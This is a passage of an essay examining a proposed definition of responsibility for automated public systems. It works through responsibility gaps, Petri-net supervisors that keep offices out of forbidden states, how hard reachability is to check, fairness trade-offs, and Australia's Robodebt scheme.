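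Learning systems make both conditions harder to meet. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. Since blaming the machine makes no sense either, this leaves a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is answerable for serious harm. Critics reply that people who release a machine they can't predict are answerable for that decision.

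Forbidden regions can narrow this gap, which is one of the best arguments in Basir's favour. The engineers who build a safety filter know which states it excludes, even though they do not know what the learning controller will do next. If the car hits the wall anyway, it makes sense to ask them why their model of the brakes was wrong. The gap remains for harms inside the allowed set, because nobody has promised to prevent those.

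Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions in 2018 for *meaningful human control*, a related proposal. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts their responsibility for it. A well-documented filter helps with tracing, but it meets the tracking condition only as far as its boundary reflects the right reasons. The car with dry-road settings fails the tracking condition in the rain, even if every part works as its engineers intended.

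### Safe by luck

Suppose two benefits offices use the same risk score, and neither has a rule about how far staff may rely on it. In the first, staff stop checking the scores within a year. The second happens to have a few stubborn employees who keep checking, so it never enters the forbidden region.

Basir states the requirement in two ways, which lead to different conclusions here. One version requires the actual state x(t) to stay in the allowed set at all times. The first office fails this condition, and the second meets it only by luck. His formal definition requires that no forbidden state be reachable. Both offices fail that condition, because the second could also have entered a forbidden state.

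The second verdict is better. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a driver who has not had his brakes checked and runs over a child who steps into the road. Another driver, just as careless, gets home safely because no child appears. People blame the first driver far more, but the reachability condition treats the two drivers alike, as it does the two offices.

But it cannot detect every kind of luck. A third office has bought a cheap licence that covers only 100 scores a day, so its staff have to decide the other 400 cases themselves. Suppose this makes it impossible for the office to become dependent on the score. The office then meets the definition, although it bought the licence only to save money and nobody there has thought about the danger. If a new manager buys a full licence, the protection disappears without anyone knowing it existed. If asked to justify its use of the score,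 the office would have no good answer.

The definition is also all-or-nothing. An office with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever entering the forbidden region fails it, and so does one with a 50% chance, so the definition does not distinguish careful organisations from careless ones.

### Pushed in from outside

Suppose an office has done everything well. It limits how many cases each employee handles, audits the software and keeps a reserve of trained reviewers. Then the government halves its budget overnight but still requires it to decide the same number of claims. Human review collapses, and the office enters the forbidden region.

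Whether the office was responsible depends on whether the model included the budget cut. Basir lists institutional change and adversarial pressure among the disturbances that can affect a system. If the model allows budget cuts of any size, the largest safe set is empty and nobody can run a responsible office. If the model leaves out large cuts, the office met the definition until the cut, after which the model no longer described it. Basir does not explain how to choose between these models.

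RSS addresses the same problem on the road by limiting the disturbances a car is responsible for handling. A car must allow for the car in front braking at up to b_f, but it is not at fault for a collision caused by harder braking. An office could have a similar rule, for example that it must be able to withstand a cut of 10% a year and the loss of any one supplier. It would then be at fault if a 5% cut caused human review to collapse, but not if a 50% cut did.

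The definition also doesn't cover what a system should do once it is in the forbidden region. An office that reopens the affected cases and compensates people has behaved more responsibly than one that hides the problem, but under the definition both have failed in the same way. Basir's 2025 paper is better on this point because it provides for appeals and a redress officer to correct wrong decisions.

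### Basir's best reply

Basir could reply that these cases are about blame, while his definition is about what designers have to build. He doesn't discuss blame at length, but the 2026 paper supports this reading. It calls responsibility "a design concern" because a system's structure determines, before release, which states the system can reach, and it concludes that responsibility is not a question of intent.

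On this reading, "responsible" works like "roadworthy". A car can be roadworthy through a lucky choice of parts, and a landslide can wreck a roadworthy car. The standard is still useful because an inspector can apply it without asking what anybody intended. The office with the cheap licence passes inspection today but needs another inspection when it buys the full licence. The office that lost half its budget fails inspection after the cut, but this doesn't mean anyone is to blame.

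The reply is convincing within limits, but it narrows the definition. A roadworthiness standard is one part of responsible driving, so "if and only if" would have to apply to a well-designed system, not to responsibility in general. A duty also has to belong to somebody, and the 2026 definition names no one. The 2025 paper assigns tasks to a governance board, a council of affected people, a compliance officer, a redress officer and an engineer. In Ryan and colleagues' terms, the 2026 paper describes what the system must be like, and the 2025 paper describes the role responsibilities of the people who keep it that way.

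Those people can have a duty to do only what is within their control. A workable version of the duty would require them to make every forbidden state unreachable under a stated range of disturbances, and to have good evidence that they have done so. The first requirement covers the condition of control and the second covers the condition of knowledge, which the office with the cheap licence would fail. Somebody still has to decide which disturbances the range includes. In the 2025 paper, the governance board decides what level of risk is acceptable, but Basir gives it no method for deciding which budget cuts, staff losses or attacks an office must be able to survive.

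## Can bad states be made unreachable in a public office?

An office changes when somebody files a claim, makes a decision or resigns, so Basir models institutions as *Petri nets*. Engineers use these nets to model factories, computer networks and communication protocols, and in 2015 the computer scientist Wil van der Aalst called business process management their "killer app".

### Tokens and the firing rule

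A Petri net has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, the events that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. Arrows show which places an event takes from and adds to. Each arrow has a weight, normally one, which is the number of tokens taken or added. The state of the net, called its *marking*, is the number of tokens in each place.

Suppose an office has two free reviewers and five waiting files. The event "start a review" takes one token from "free reviewers" and one from "waiting files", and puts one in "under review". The event "finish a review" takes that token, puts one in "decided" and returns one to "free reviewers". After two starts, three files are waiting but no reviewer is free, so a third review cannot start until a reviewer finishes. Under this *firing rule*, an event can occur only if every place it takes tokens from has enough of them. The rule determines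 which events are possible, but not which will happen or when.

The marking after any series of events follows from a single equation, which Moody and Antsaklis (2000), in *Petri Net Supervisors for DES with Uncontrollable and Unobservable Transitions*, use throughout:

M = M₀ + Du

Here M₀ is the starting marking, u lists how often each event has occurred, and D is a table with a row for each place and a column for each event. Each entry in D is the number of tokens that the event adds to the place, and is negative if the event removes tokens.

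Under the equation, a marking depends on how often each event has occurred and not on the order, and the firing rule uses only the current marking. A marking therefore compresses a system's history into a single state, as a Markov decision process does. This weakens one of Basir's reasons for preferring Petri nets to Markov decision processes, which is that tokens record the history. The real advantages of Petri nets are practical, since a net can show several activities going on at once and is usually much smaller than a list of every possible state.

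### Basir's risk-scoring office

Basir's main institutional example is a public agency that scores cases for risk, for instance to decide which benefit claims to investigate. A caseworker sees the score with a short explanation and a recommendation, and is officially free to disagree. But the caseworker has deadlines, and agreeing is faster. Once supervisors treat the score as standard practice, agreeing is also safer for the caseworker's career. Overrides become rare, and managers move staff from reviewing to processing. Earlier scores influence whom the agency investigates, and the agency trains the next version of the software on the results. All this can happen while the software's measured accuracy improves and nobody breaks a written rule.

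The net has six places and six events.

| Number | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | staff time, training and authority to override | the software presents a score |
| 2 | scores present in the workflow | a caseworker defers to the score |
| 3 | the institution's reliance on scores | managers write the score into a procedure |
| 4 | capacity for oversight and review | managers reduce oversight because the software seems reliable |
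| 5 | changes in the public's behaviour | people adapt to being scored |
| 6 | data shaped by earlier scores | engineers retrain the model on that data |

Basir describes the forbidden markings in words, including those where human discretion has effectively disappeared, reliance exceeds review capacity, or there is too much score-shaped data to audit. He gives no starting marking, arrow weights or list of reachable markings, so nobody can yet apply his definition of responsibility to this office.

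The definition in this example also contains a slip. Basir chooses the forbidden markings from the reachable ones and then requires that none of them be reachable, which is possible only if no markings are forbidden. His general definition avoids this by choosing from all possible markings.

### The loop under the firing rule

According to Basir, the danger lies in a feedback loop. With p for places and t for events, numbered as in the table, he writes it as

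p₂ → t₂ → p₃ → t₄ → p₄ → t₆ → p₂

In a Petri net, an arrow from an event to a place means that the event adds tokens to the place. Event t₄ is a reduction in oversight, and p₄ is the capacity for oversight. An office with five units of oversight capacity would therefore have six after cutting oversight. The same event would take a token from p₃, lowering the office's reliance on the scores.

We can start the loop with one score in the workflow, no reliance and five units of oversight. When the caseworker defers, the score becomes a unit of reliance. The cut in oversight turns that unit into a sixth unit of oversight. Retraining then turns the sixth unit back into a score, which returns the office to its starting state. If these are the only arrows between the three places, their total number of tokens never changes, so the loop cannot build up anything.

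The arrows make more sense as a diagram of influences, in which reliance leads to cuts and cuts affect oversight. Basir also uses the loop in his traffic-control example, and his explanation of it in the office example still refers to emergency vehicles and congestion.

The net can be repaired by making the cut in oversight take a token from p₄ and require some reliance without using it up. For example, one arrow can take three tokens from p₃ and another can return them. Three scores, three deferrals and five cuts then take the office from five units of oversight to none. The repaired net does show the drift that worries Basir, so somebody can now look for a way to stop it.

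### Ten reviewers and seven permits

A smaller net can show how an office makes a marking unreachable. Suppose the office has ten reviewers. Its managers can write part of the reviewers' work into fixed rules, and each time they do, they reassign one reviewer to other duties. A reassignment takes a token from "reviewers" and puts one in "codified rules". Markings with fewer than three reviewers are forbidden.

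Without any control, the number of reviewers can fall to zero. To prevent this, engineers add a *monitor place*, whose tokens work like permits. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, show how to calculate its arrows and its starting tokens. With R for the number of reviewers and m for the number of permits, the steps are:

1. Write the rule as a sum that must not exceed a fixed number. Here R ≥ 3 becomes −R ≤ −3.
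2. Add m to the left side to turn the rule into an equation, −R + m = −3, so m = R − 3.
3. Draw arrows that keep the equation true. A reassignment lowers R by one, so it must also take one permit.
4. Calculate the starting number of permits, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

After seven reassignments, three reviewers and no permits remain. The firing rule then prevents an eighth reassignment, because a place cannot hold fewer than zero tokens. In a real office, the permits could be seven numbered forms, and the personnel department would refuse any reassignment without one.

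The equation m = R − 3 is a *place invariant*, a weighted sum of tokens that never changes. It holds however the managers choose their reassignments, even when they follow advice from software that keeps learning. The monitor blocks only reassignments that would leave fewer than three reviewers, so it is a least restrictive filter, like the one in the theorem about reinforcement learning.

A single matrix multiplication handles several rules at once. If the rules are LM ≤ b, the monitors' rows in the table of events are −LD, and the monitors start with b − LM₀ tokens. Each new kind of event needs a new column in the table. Hiring a reviewer raises R and so returns a permit, while lending one to another department lowers R and so must take a permit. If the managers introduce such loans without connecting them to the monitor, the office can run out of reviewers while it still has permits.

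### Resignations

Reviewers can also resign, and managers cannot forbid it. Someone applying the method mechanically would draw an arrow from the monitor to the resignation event, and in the resulting net nobody could resign once the permits were gone. The proof would be correct for the net, but people in the real office would still resign.

Moody and Antsaklis test for this problem by multiplying the rule's coefficients by the columns of D for the uncontrollable events. If every result is zero or less, the monitor never has to block an uncontrollable event. Here the rule's coefficient for reviewers is −1 and a resignation changes their number by −1, so the result is +1 and the rule fails the test.

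If any number of reviewers may resign, the managers cannot make the bad states unreachable. Eight resignations would reduce the office from ten reviewers to two, even if the managers never reassigned anybody. The largest safe set is therefore empty, as it was for the car in a wind stronger than its brakes.

Suppose instead that at most two reviewers will resign. The net needs another place, with Q tokens for the resignations still to come. It starts with two, and each resignation takes one token from it and one from the reviewers. The rule then has to be stricter:

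R ≥ 3 + Q

This rule passes the test because a resignation lowers both sides by one. The monitor now starts with 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 permits, so the managers can reassign five people.

| Reassignments | Reviewers left | Reviewers left after two resignations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 |

If nobody resigns, the office keeps five reviewers, two more than it needs. Those two people are the office's braking distance.

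An office that runs for decades will have more than two resignations, so the limit has to apply to a period such as a year. At the start of each year Q resets to two, and the office needs at least five reviewers to satisfy the rule. If only three are left, it has to hire two more before the year begins. The monitor, like any Ramadge and Wonham supervisor, cannot make anybody hire, so the guarantee also depends on replacements arriving on time.

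Some enforcement programs change events instead of blocking them. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) covers programs that must react at every step, so the enforcer may not stop or delay anything. It replaces a forbidden input or output with a permitted one. In an office, an enforcer could change an order to reassign three people into an order to reassign one. But changing the input "a reviewer has resigned" would falsify the record without bringing the reviewer back.

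### The largest controllable language

The reviewer example is a small case of the theory of Ramadge and Wonham, which starts from the sequences of events the designer would permit. A set of sequences is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can extend a sequence in the set into one outside it. A supervisor can then enforce the set by blocking only events it is able to block.

With at most two resignations, the office without a supervisor has 30 reachable markings, and 21 of them have at least three reviewers. We find the safe markings among these 21 by deleting every marking from which a resignation leads out of the set, and repeating until there are none left to delete.

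- With three reviewers and a resignation still to come, the next resignation leaves two. This rules out the markings after seven reassignments and no resignations, and after six reassignments and one resignation.
- After six reassignments and no resignations, the office has four reviewers. A resignation now leads to one of the markings just deleted, so this marking has to go as well.

The other 18 markings are safe, and they are exactly those with at most five reassignments. The planner of the Friday office assistants also worked backwards from forbidden states.

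Petri net researchers call the 21 markings *legal* and the 18 *admissible*, as in *Transformation From Legal-marking Set to Admissible-marking Set of Petri Nets* (2015). Basir calls the 21 "admissible markings". If he forbade only the other nine and blocked each event that led directly to one of them, the office could still make a sixth reassignment and then lose two people.

Tightening the rule gives the largest safe set in this example, but not always. Moody and Antsaklis point out that the least restrictive safe policy may not correspond to any single inequality, so they also describe supervisors that accept a marking if it satisfies at least one of several inequalities. When they wrote, even these supervisors were known to be the least restrictive only for some kinds of net, and the general question was still open.

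### Everybody is safe and nobody can move

In a standard exercise in the field, a supervisor locks and unlocks doors in a five-room maze so that a cat and a mouse never meet. If it can lock every door, five monitors are enough, one for each room. In the original version, however, one door between rooms 2 and 4 never locks for the cat, so the supervisor has to treat those two rooms as one and allow at most one animal in them.

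Yamalidou and colleagues describe how the animals can still get stuck, even if they never meet. Suppose the mouse is in room 4 and the cat enters room 1. The cat may not go on to room 2, because from there it could reach the mouse. The mouse can leave room 4 only through room 1, where the cat is, so neither can get home. To prevent this, the supervisor must allow at most one animal in total across rooms 1, 2 and 4.

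The last three reviewers can also get stuck. Suppose each decision needs a second signature, and a reviewer keeps a file until a free colleague has signed it. If all three pick up a file at the same time, nobody is free to sign and the work stops. The office still has three reviewers, so it has not entered the forbidden region. A second monitor that lets at most two reviewers hold files awaiting a signature would keep at least one free to sign.

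### Events that nobody can see

The supervisor has also had to notice each reassignment and resignation. Other events in Basir's office leave no trace. For example, when a caseworker agrees with a score, the record looks the same whether they studied the file or never opened it.

Moody and Antsaklis call such events *unobservable*. A monitor can neither block nor count them, so its rule must give exactly zero in their test. They illustrate this with a robotic assembly cell in which three robots share two tools. If the supervisor cannot observe the robots' separate steps, it cannot detect when a tool is free. The tightened rule allows only two robots to work at a time, so two tools are always enough.

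Basir's requirement that reliance must not exceed review capacity has the same difficulty. In the repaired net it reads p₃ ≤ p₄, with the name of each place standing for its number of tokens. Deferring raises p₃ by one, so a monitor would have to block an event that nobody can see. But the office can control how many scores it presents, and each score can lead to at most one deferral. It can therefore treat every score as a deferral from the moment it appears:

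p₂ + p₃ ≤ p₄

Deferring moves a token from p₂ to p₃ and leaves the left side unchanged, so the rule passes the test. Presenting a score now takes a permit, and an override can return one because it is visible.

With five units of oversight, the office gets only five permits. It could have each unit cover 1,000 scores, which would give it 5,000 permits, and each cut in oversight would then use up 1,000. But caseworkers who agree with a score after a careful review also use up permits, because nobody can distinguish them from those who agree without one. None of Basir's six events lowers reliance or restores oversight. Unless the office adds an event that does, such as retraining its staff, the permits will eventually run out and it will have to stop using the software.

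This is a strict guarantee for the net, but it assumes that one can count reliance in tokens and compare it with oversight, which is much less certain than counting reviewers.

### How hard it is to check a net

The monitors were calculated from the rules and the table of events, without searching the markings. Checking an existing net, as an auditor must, may be much harder. The *reachability problem* is to decide whether a net can get from one given marking to another. *Quantum Techniques for Stochastic Mechanics* (2012) explains that if it can, a program that tries longer and longer sequences of events will eventually find this out. If it cannot, as an auditor of Basir's office hopes is true of the bad markings, the search may never end, because the number of tokens may grow without limit.

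In 1981 Ernst Mayr found an algorithm that always gives an answer, so the problem is *decidable*. How long such an algorithm must take remained open for another forty years. Czerwiński and Orlikowski, in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), and Jérôme Leroux, in *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021), independently settled the question.

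The answer uses a family of functions, each of which grows faster than the one before. The first is F₁(n) = 2n. Each later function starts from 1 and applies the previous one n times, so F₂(n) = 2ⁿ, and F₃(n) is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function is Fₙ(n), which is 16 for n = 3 but a tower of 65,536 twos for n = 4. A problem is *Ackermann-complete* if some algorithm solves it in time that grows roughly like this function, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better on the hardest nets.

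These results describe the worst case and depend on the size of the net. Czerwiński and Orlikowski prove that the time must grow at least as fast as a tower of twos for systems with 18 counters, which correspond to places. Their theorem does not cover a six-place net like Basir's. For general nets, however, *Compiling Petri Net Mutual Reachability in Presburger* (2022) notes that no efficient tool exists for the full problem.

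### "At least" and "at most"

The *coverability problem* is to decide whether a net can reach a marking with *at least* a given number of tokens in certain places. It is easier than reachability because extra tokens never prevent an event under the firing rule, so a program does not have to track exact numbers. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the net. This is still far less than reachability needs, and efficient tools for coverability exist.

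Which question Basir's forbidden markings pose depends on the direction of their limits. His traffic example forbids markings in which

p₁ ≥ q, p₃ ≥ r and p₄ ≤ e

where p₁ counts the vehicles in queues, p₃ is reliance on the automatic controller and p₄ is the capacity to give emergency vehicles priority. With only the first two limits, this would be a coverability problem. The third requires the net to have used up tokens, and a marking with more tokens no longer counts. In general, the mixed condition therefore poses the harder reachability problem. The office has the same mixture, since the disappearance of human discretion is an "at most" condition and excessive reliance is an "at least" condition.

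If a place has a maximum, an "at most" condition on it can be rewritten as an "at least" condition on a second place. In the net with ten reviewers and no resignations, the reviewers and the codified rules always add up to ten, so "at most two reviewers" means the same as "at least eight codified rules", which is a coverability question. Czerwiński and Orlikowski use this method in their proof, pairing a counter that never exceeds M with a second one so that the two always add up to M. Basir lists places with a limited capacity among his safeguards but does not specify the limits. If he set a maximum of 20 for p₄ and added a place for lost capacity, "at most 3" would become "at least 17 lost".

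### Safeguards that make checking impossible

Basir's list of safeguards also includes *inhibitor arcs*. Unlike an ordinary arrow, which can require tokens to be present, an inhibitor arc lets an event occur only if a place is empty. An office might use one to allow automatic decisions only when no appeals are waiting.

Reachability is still decidable in a net with one inhibitor arc, but not in a net with two. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two counters can run any computer program if it can increase them, decrease them and test whether they are zero. Two places, each with an inhibitor arc, can act as these counters. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such nets could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

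An engineer who adds two of these safeguards to a net may put it in a class for which no general method of checking exists. Some nets in the class are still easy to check, and the problem disappears if the places that the arcs test can hold only a limited number of tokens. Suppose the office can hold at most 50 waiting appeals. A second place counts the free slots, and the queue is empty exactly when there are 50 free slots. An ordinary arc that takes 50 tokens from the second place, with another that returns them, can then replace the inhibitor arc.

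An office has a limited number of staff, desks and open files, so a net with a maximum for every place is a reasonable model. Such a net has finitely many markings, so a computer can in principle check them all. But six places with up to 100 tokens each have 101⁶ markings, or about 10¹², which would take about 12 days to check at a million per second. Ten such places would take about 3.5 million years.

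Some of these markings may be unreachable, and good software skips many of them. Monitor places make the search unnecessary. For three rules in a net with six places and six events, the matrix multiplication takes 108 small multiplications, whether the places hold ten tokens or a million. *Supervision Based on Place Invariants* (Iordache and Antsaklis, 2006) describes how to extend this approach to events that nobody can block or see, still without examining the reachable markings. An agency that wants Basir's guarantee would therefore do better to build its procedures around a few such rules than to design them freely and check them afterwards.

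## Where does reachability analysis fail for institutions?

Part of the method carries over to institutions with a little arithmetic, as it did for the office with the falling autonomy score. Suppose a hospital must keep its fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of urgent cases its triage software misses, below 5 percentage points. The gap widens by at most 0.5 points a month, auditors measure it every three months, and a correction takes two months to work. Staff therefore have to act at

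5 − 0.5 × (3 + 2) = 2.5 points

Monthly audits would raise this trigger to 3.5 points. Basir notes that reports also arrive late, and a one-month delay would lower the trigger from 2.5 to 2 points.

Sampling error can use up the whole margin. If the software misses about 10% of urgent cases and each audit covers 1,000 urgent cases per group, two standard errors of the gap come to 2.7 points. An audit could report a gap of 2.5 points when the true gap is zero. Allowing for this error as well would push the trigger below zero, so the hospital would have to correct the software constantly. Reducing two standard errors to 0.5 points would take about 29,000 urgent cases per group.

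### Who knows the drift rate?

A mechanic can measure how hard a car brakes, but the figure of 0.5 points a month depends on patients, staff, software and management. Suppose the gap never grew faster than that in the past 24 months. If all months are alike, the largest increase is equally likely to fall in any of those 24 months or the next five, so the chance that it falls in the next five is 5/29, or about 17%. After a budget cut or a new software version, the months are no longer alike, and the past increases are a poor guide to future ones.

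The hospital can partly control how fast the gap widens. If a new version would widen the gap by 4 points, introducing it to another tenth of patients each month limits the increase to roughly 0.4 points a month. This doesn't limit changes from outside, such as a new group of patients moving into the area.

A hospital without records might borrow the figure from another hospital. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three colleagues warned against this kind of borrowing in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which Basir cites. They describe five "traps" for people who fit social problems into technical models. One of them, the *portability trap*, is assuming that a solution designed for one social setting will work in another.

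### What the state leaves out

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 eligible people in each of two groups, and 400 people in one group stop applying because they fear an investigation. If the software treats all the remaining applicants equally well, the fairness gap among them is zero, even though 40% of one group receive nothing. An audit of the office's files cannot find these people because they have no files. Selbst and colleagues call this the *framing trap*, in which the model leaves out part of the system that has to be fair.

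A model of a car leaves out almost everything too. Engineers treat what is missing as a disturbance and assume a limit on its strength. This works for an influence that stays within the limit, but not for one that builds up. If the 400 people tell their friends about the investigations, that number may grow every year.

Basir (2026) writes that the state space of a socio-technical system is not static, and that even its dimensions change as the system runs. This is plausible for an institution, but it makes reachability analysis harder to apply, because a proof of invariance covers a fixed list of variables. When a new variable starts to matter, somebody has to add it and redo the proof.

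### Managing the number

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Suppose an office requires staff to override at least 5% of risk scores, as evidence that they can still disagree with the software. A caseworker with 1,000 cases can most easily comply by changing 50 scores from "medium" to "low" in cases where this doesn't affect the decision. The office then meets its 5% minimum even if nobody challenges a refusal.

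More measures help, especially if staff cannot prepare for them. Basir recommends randomized inspections, interviews and consultations with affected communities. An auditor could also decide 100 randomly chosen cases again without seeing the scores, and compare the results. This gives a much better estimate of whether people are reviewing cases properly, but it cannot prove that a forbidden state is unreachable.

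Some of the difficulty would remain even if nobody cheated. Selbst and colleagues describe a *formalism trap*, the mistake of expecting a formula to capture the whole meaning of a concept such as fairness, which also depends on procedure, on context and on people being able to contest it. A claimant who received the right amount without a hearing may reasonably think the process was unfair.

### People respond to the model

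In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people take the policy into account in their decisions. Before it had a trigger, the hospital measured its drift at 0.5 points per month. Once managers know that a reading of 2.5 points leads to an expensive correction, they may concentrate on the gap just before each audit and neglect it afterwards. The gap could then widen much faster than 0.5 points per month between audits.

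Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied a related problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if it changes the data it is about. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with settings θ. A model is stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model again. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

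ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the training objective's gradient responds to its inputs, and γ how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The data therefore have to respond weakly enough.

A stable model can still be in the forbidden region. Suppose claimants who fear an investigation give vaguer answers, which raise their risk scores. The software flags 2% of claims in its first year, and in each later year it flags 2% plus half the previous year's share. The share rises to 3%, 3.5% and then 3.75%, approaching 4%. If the office can review at most 3.6% of claims, the flagged claims exceed its capacity in the fourth year, even though retraining is converging. Selbst and colleagues use the term *ripple effect trap* for overlooking how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.

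The office can use control theory to address this by treating people's responses as a disturbance and planning for the strongest one. If each year's share is at most 2% plus half the previous year's share, reviewers for 4% of claims will always be enough. But the office first has to find out that the response is no stronger than that. A pilot can provide some evidence, though people may react differently to a small trial than to a well-known national programme.

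### Which states are forbidden?

Even with perfect measurements, people may disagree about where to draw the boundary. Suppose 10% of claims in one group and 20% in another contain serious errors. Some people want a flagged claim to be equally likely to contain an error in both groups. Others want the software to miss the same share of faulty claims in both. Claimants' representatives want the share of correct claims that get flagged to differ by at most 5 percentage points between the groups.

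In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects these demands:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of claims with errors, PPV is the share of flagged claims that contain errors, FNR is the share of faulty claims that the software misses, and FPR is the share of correct claims that it flags. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups, the software flags 5.2% of correct claims in one group and 11.7% in the other, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. To reduce the difference to 5 points with the same PPV, the office would have to miss 46% of faulty claims in both groups, and whether that is acceptable is a political question.

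Reachability analysis can still help by showing the consequences of each boundary before the office buys the software. Analysts can compute a safe set for each proposal and look for a procedure that satisfies everybody. If there isn't one, somebody has to decide whose boundary counts. Basir assigns that decision to a governance board, with advice from a council of affected people. This arrangement is sensible, but calling a system responsible then partly means that the board approved its limits.

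### Who may move the boundary?

In the 2026 paper, Basir measures drift against a fixed admissible set and says optimisation may not redefine that set. But he lets the people who govern the system redefine the forbidden states. An office whose autonomy score has fallen to 0.75 could therefore comply again by hiring reviewers or by persuading the board to lower the limit from 0.80 to 0.70.

Sometimes a boundary has to move for a good reason, such as a change in the law. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), a report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, concerns how the benefits agency divided people's income between payment periods before the law changed on 7 December 2020. Whether such a calculation is lawful depends on the rules for the period it covers, so a model of the agency would need the date in its state and a separate boundary for each set of rules.

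An institution can also set rules for changing the boundary. For example, it might let the board lower a limit only after 90 days' public notice and a council vote. The current limit then becomes part of the system's state, and the rules restrict how it can change. But somebody can also change the rules, so the guarantee eventually depends on a court, a parliament or some other body that people trust.

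The 2025 paper contains a formula for updating the constraints, which goes wrong in the opposite direction. With C for the set of active constraints, it is

C(t + 1) = C(t) ∪ {new or revised constraints}

The union keeps every old constraint. If the board lowers the minimum autonomy score from 0.80 to 0.70, both limits apply, so the score must still be at least 0.80. The allowed set can therefore shrink but never grow. The same is true of the largest safe set, because any safe set inside the smaller allowed set is also inside the larger one.

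If rules can be added but never withdrawn, eventually no option may satisfy them all. Suppose an office must decide 250 claims a day and review at least 80% of them, which is 200. Ten reviewers working seven hours each have 21 minutes per review. After complaints about hasty reviews, the board sets a 30-minute minimum. The reviewers can now complete only 140 reviews a day, or 56% of claims, so the office cannot satisfy all the rules. It needs 15 reviewers, or the board has to withdraw a rule, which the formula does not allow.

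Basir probably meant a revised constraint to replace the old one, since he mentions updating thresholds elsewhere. The formula would then be

C(t + 1) = (C(t) \ withdrawn constraints) ∪ new constraints

The original version at least prevents anyone from quietly relaxing a limit. The corrected version lets the board fix its mistakes, but a promise that the system will never enter some state then holds only until the board changes its mind.

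Tightening a limit can also put an institution in violation. If the hospital's fairness gap is 4 points and the board lowers the limit from 5 to 3, the hospital is in the forbidden region as soon as the new rule takes effect. The board has to announce the change early enough for the hospital to narrow the gap before then.

### Drift towards the boundary

The idea that ordinary work can carry an organisation into danger is older than Basir's papers. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as happening within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second overloads its staff, and crossing the third leads to accidents. Managers try to reduce costs and staff try to reduce effort, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

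Backup systems can hide this movement. If two people check every file, nothing visible happens when one stops checking, and the other may have stopped for the same reason. Rasmussen cited the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Decisions about the ship, harbour, timetable and crew had combined to make the accident possible, and the people who made them had each seen only part of the system.

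This is good support for Basir's view that harm can accumulate through decisions that make sense locally. Rasmussen's model gives the direction of the drift but not its speed, however, so it cannot supply a rate like 0.5 points a month. His advice also differed, because he expected economic pressure to use up added safety margins. He wanted organisations to make the boundary visible and teach people how to work near it.

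Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, comes closer to Basir's approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem in which accidents happen because nobody enforces the necessary *safety constraints*. Each level of a system, from the legislature to the machine operator, controls the level below through instructions and learns about it through feedback. If the feedback is missing or wrong, people act on false beliefs about the level below.

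One of Leveson's examples is Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water killed seven people in 2000 and made about 2,300 ill. The province had stopped testing municipal water in its own laboratories, and private laboratories had no legal duty to report bad results to the health authorities. Analysts using Leveson's method look for gaps of this kind by asking, for every control action, what could happen if somebody omits it, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too early or too late.

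The method needs neither equations nor a known drift rate, so analysts can use it for a water utility or a benefits office. It produces a list of dangers and constraints, which is weaker than a proof that a state is unreachable.

### Robodebt: drift or an unlawful rule?

Basir argues that serious institutional harm rarely comes from an explicit violation and usually accumulates through steps that each comply with policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this claim because a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence) examined it in detail.

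From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the averaging could produce a debt the person did not owe.

Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then has no income for the other 16 and correctly receives benefits. The annual total of $15,000 averages $577 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, applying this average to the 16 fortnights without income produces a false debt of about $3,800. The missing state variable is the fortnight in which the student earned the money, which cannot be recovered from the annual total. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common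 sense*, written in The Conversation by the researcher who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, notes that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year differ.

People could prevent the averaging by entering their income for each fortnight, but many did not know this. The Ombudsman found that the early letters were unclear and left out the compliance team's phone number, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017).

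*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. After a further settlement in 2025, The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put total redress, including cancelled debts, at about A$2.4 billion.

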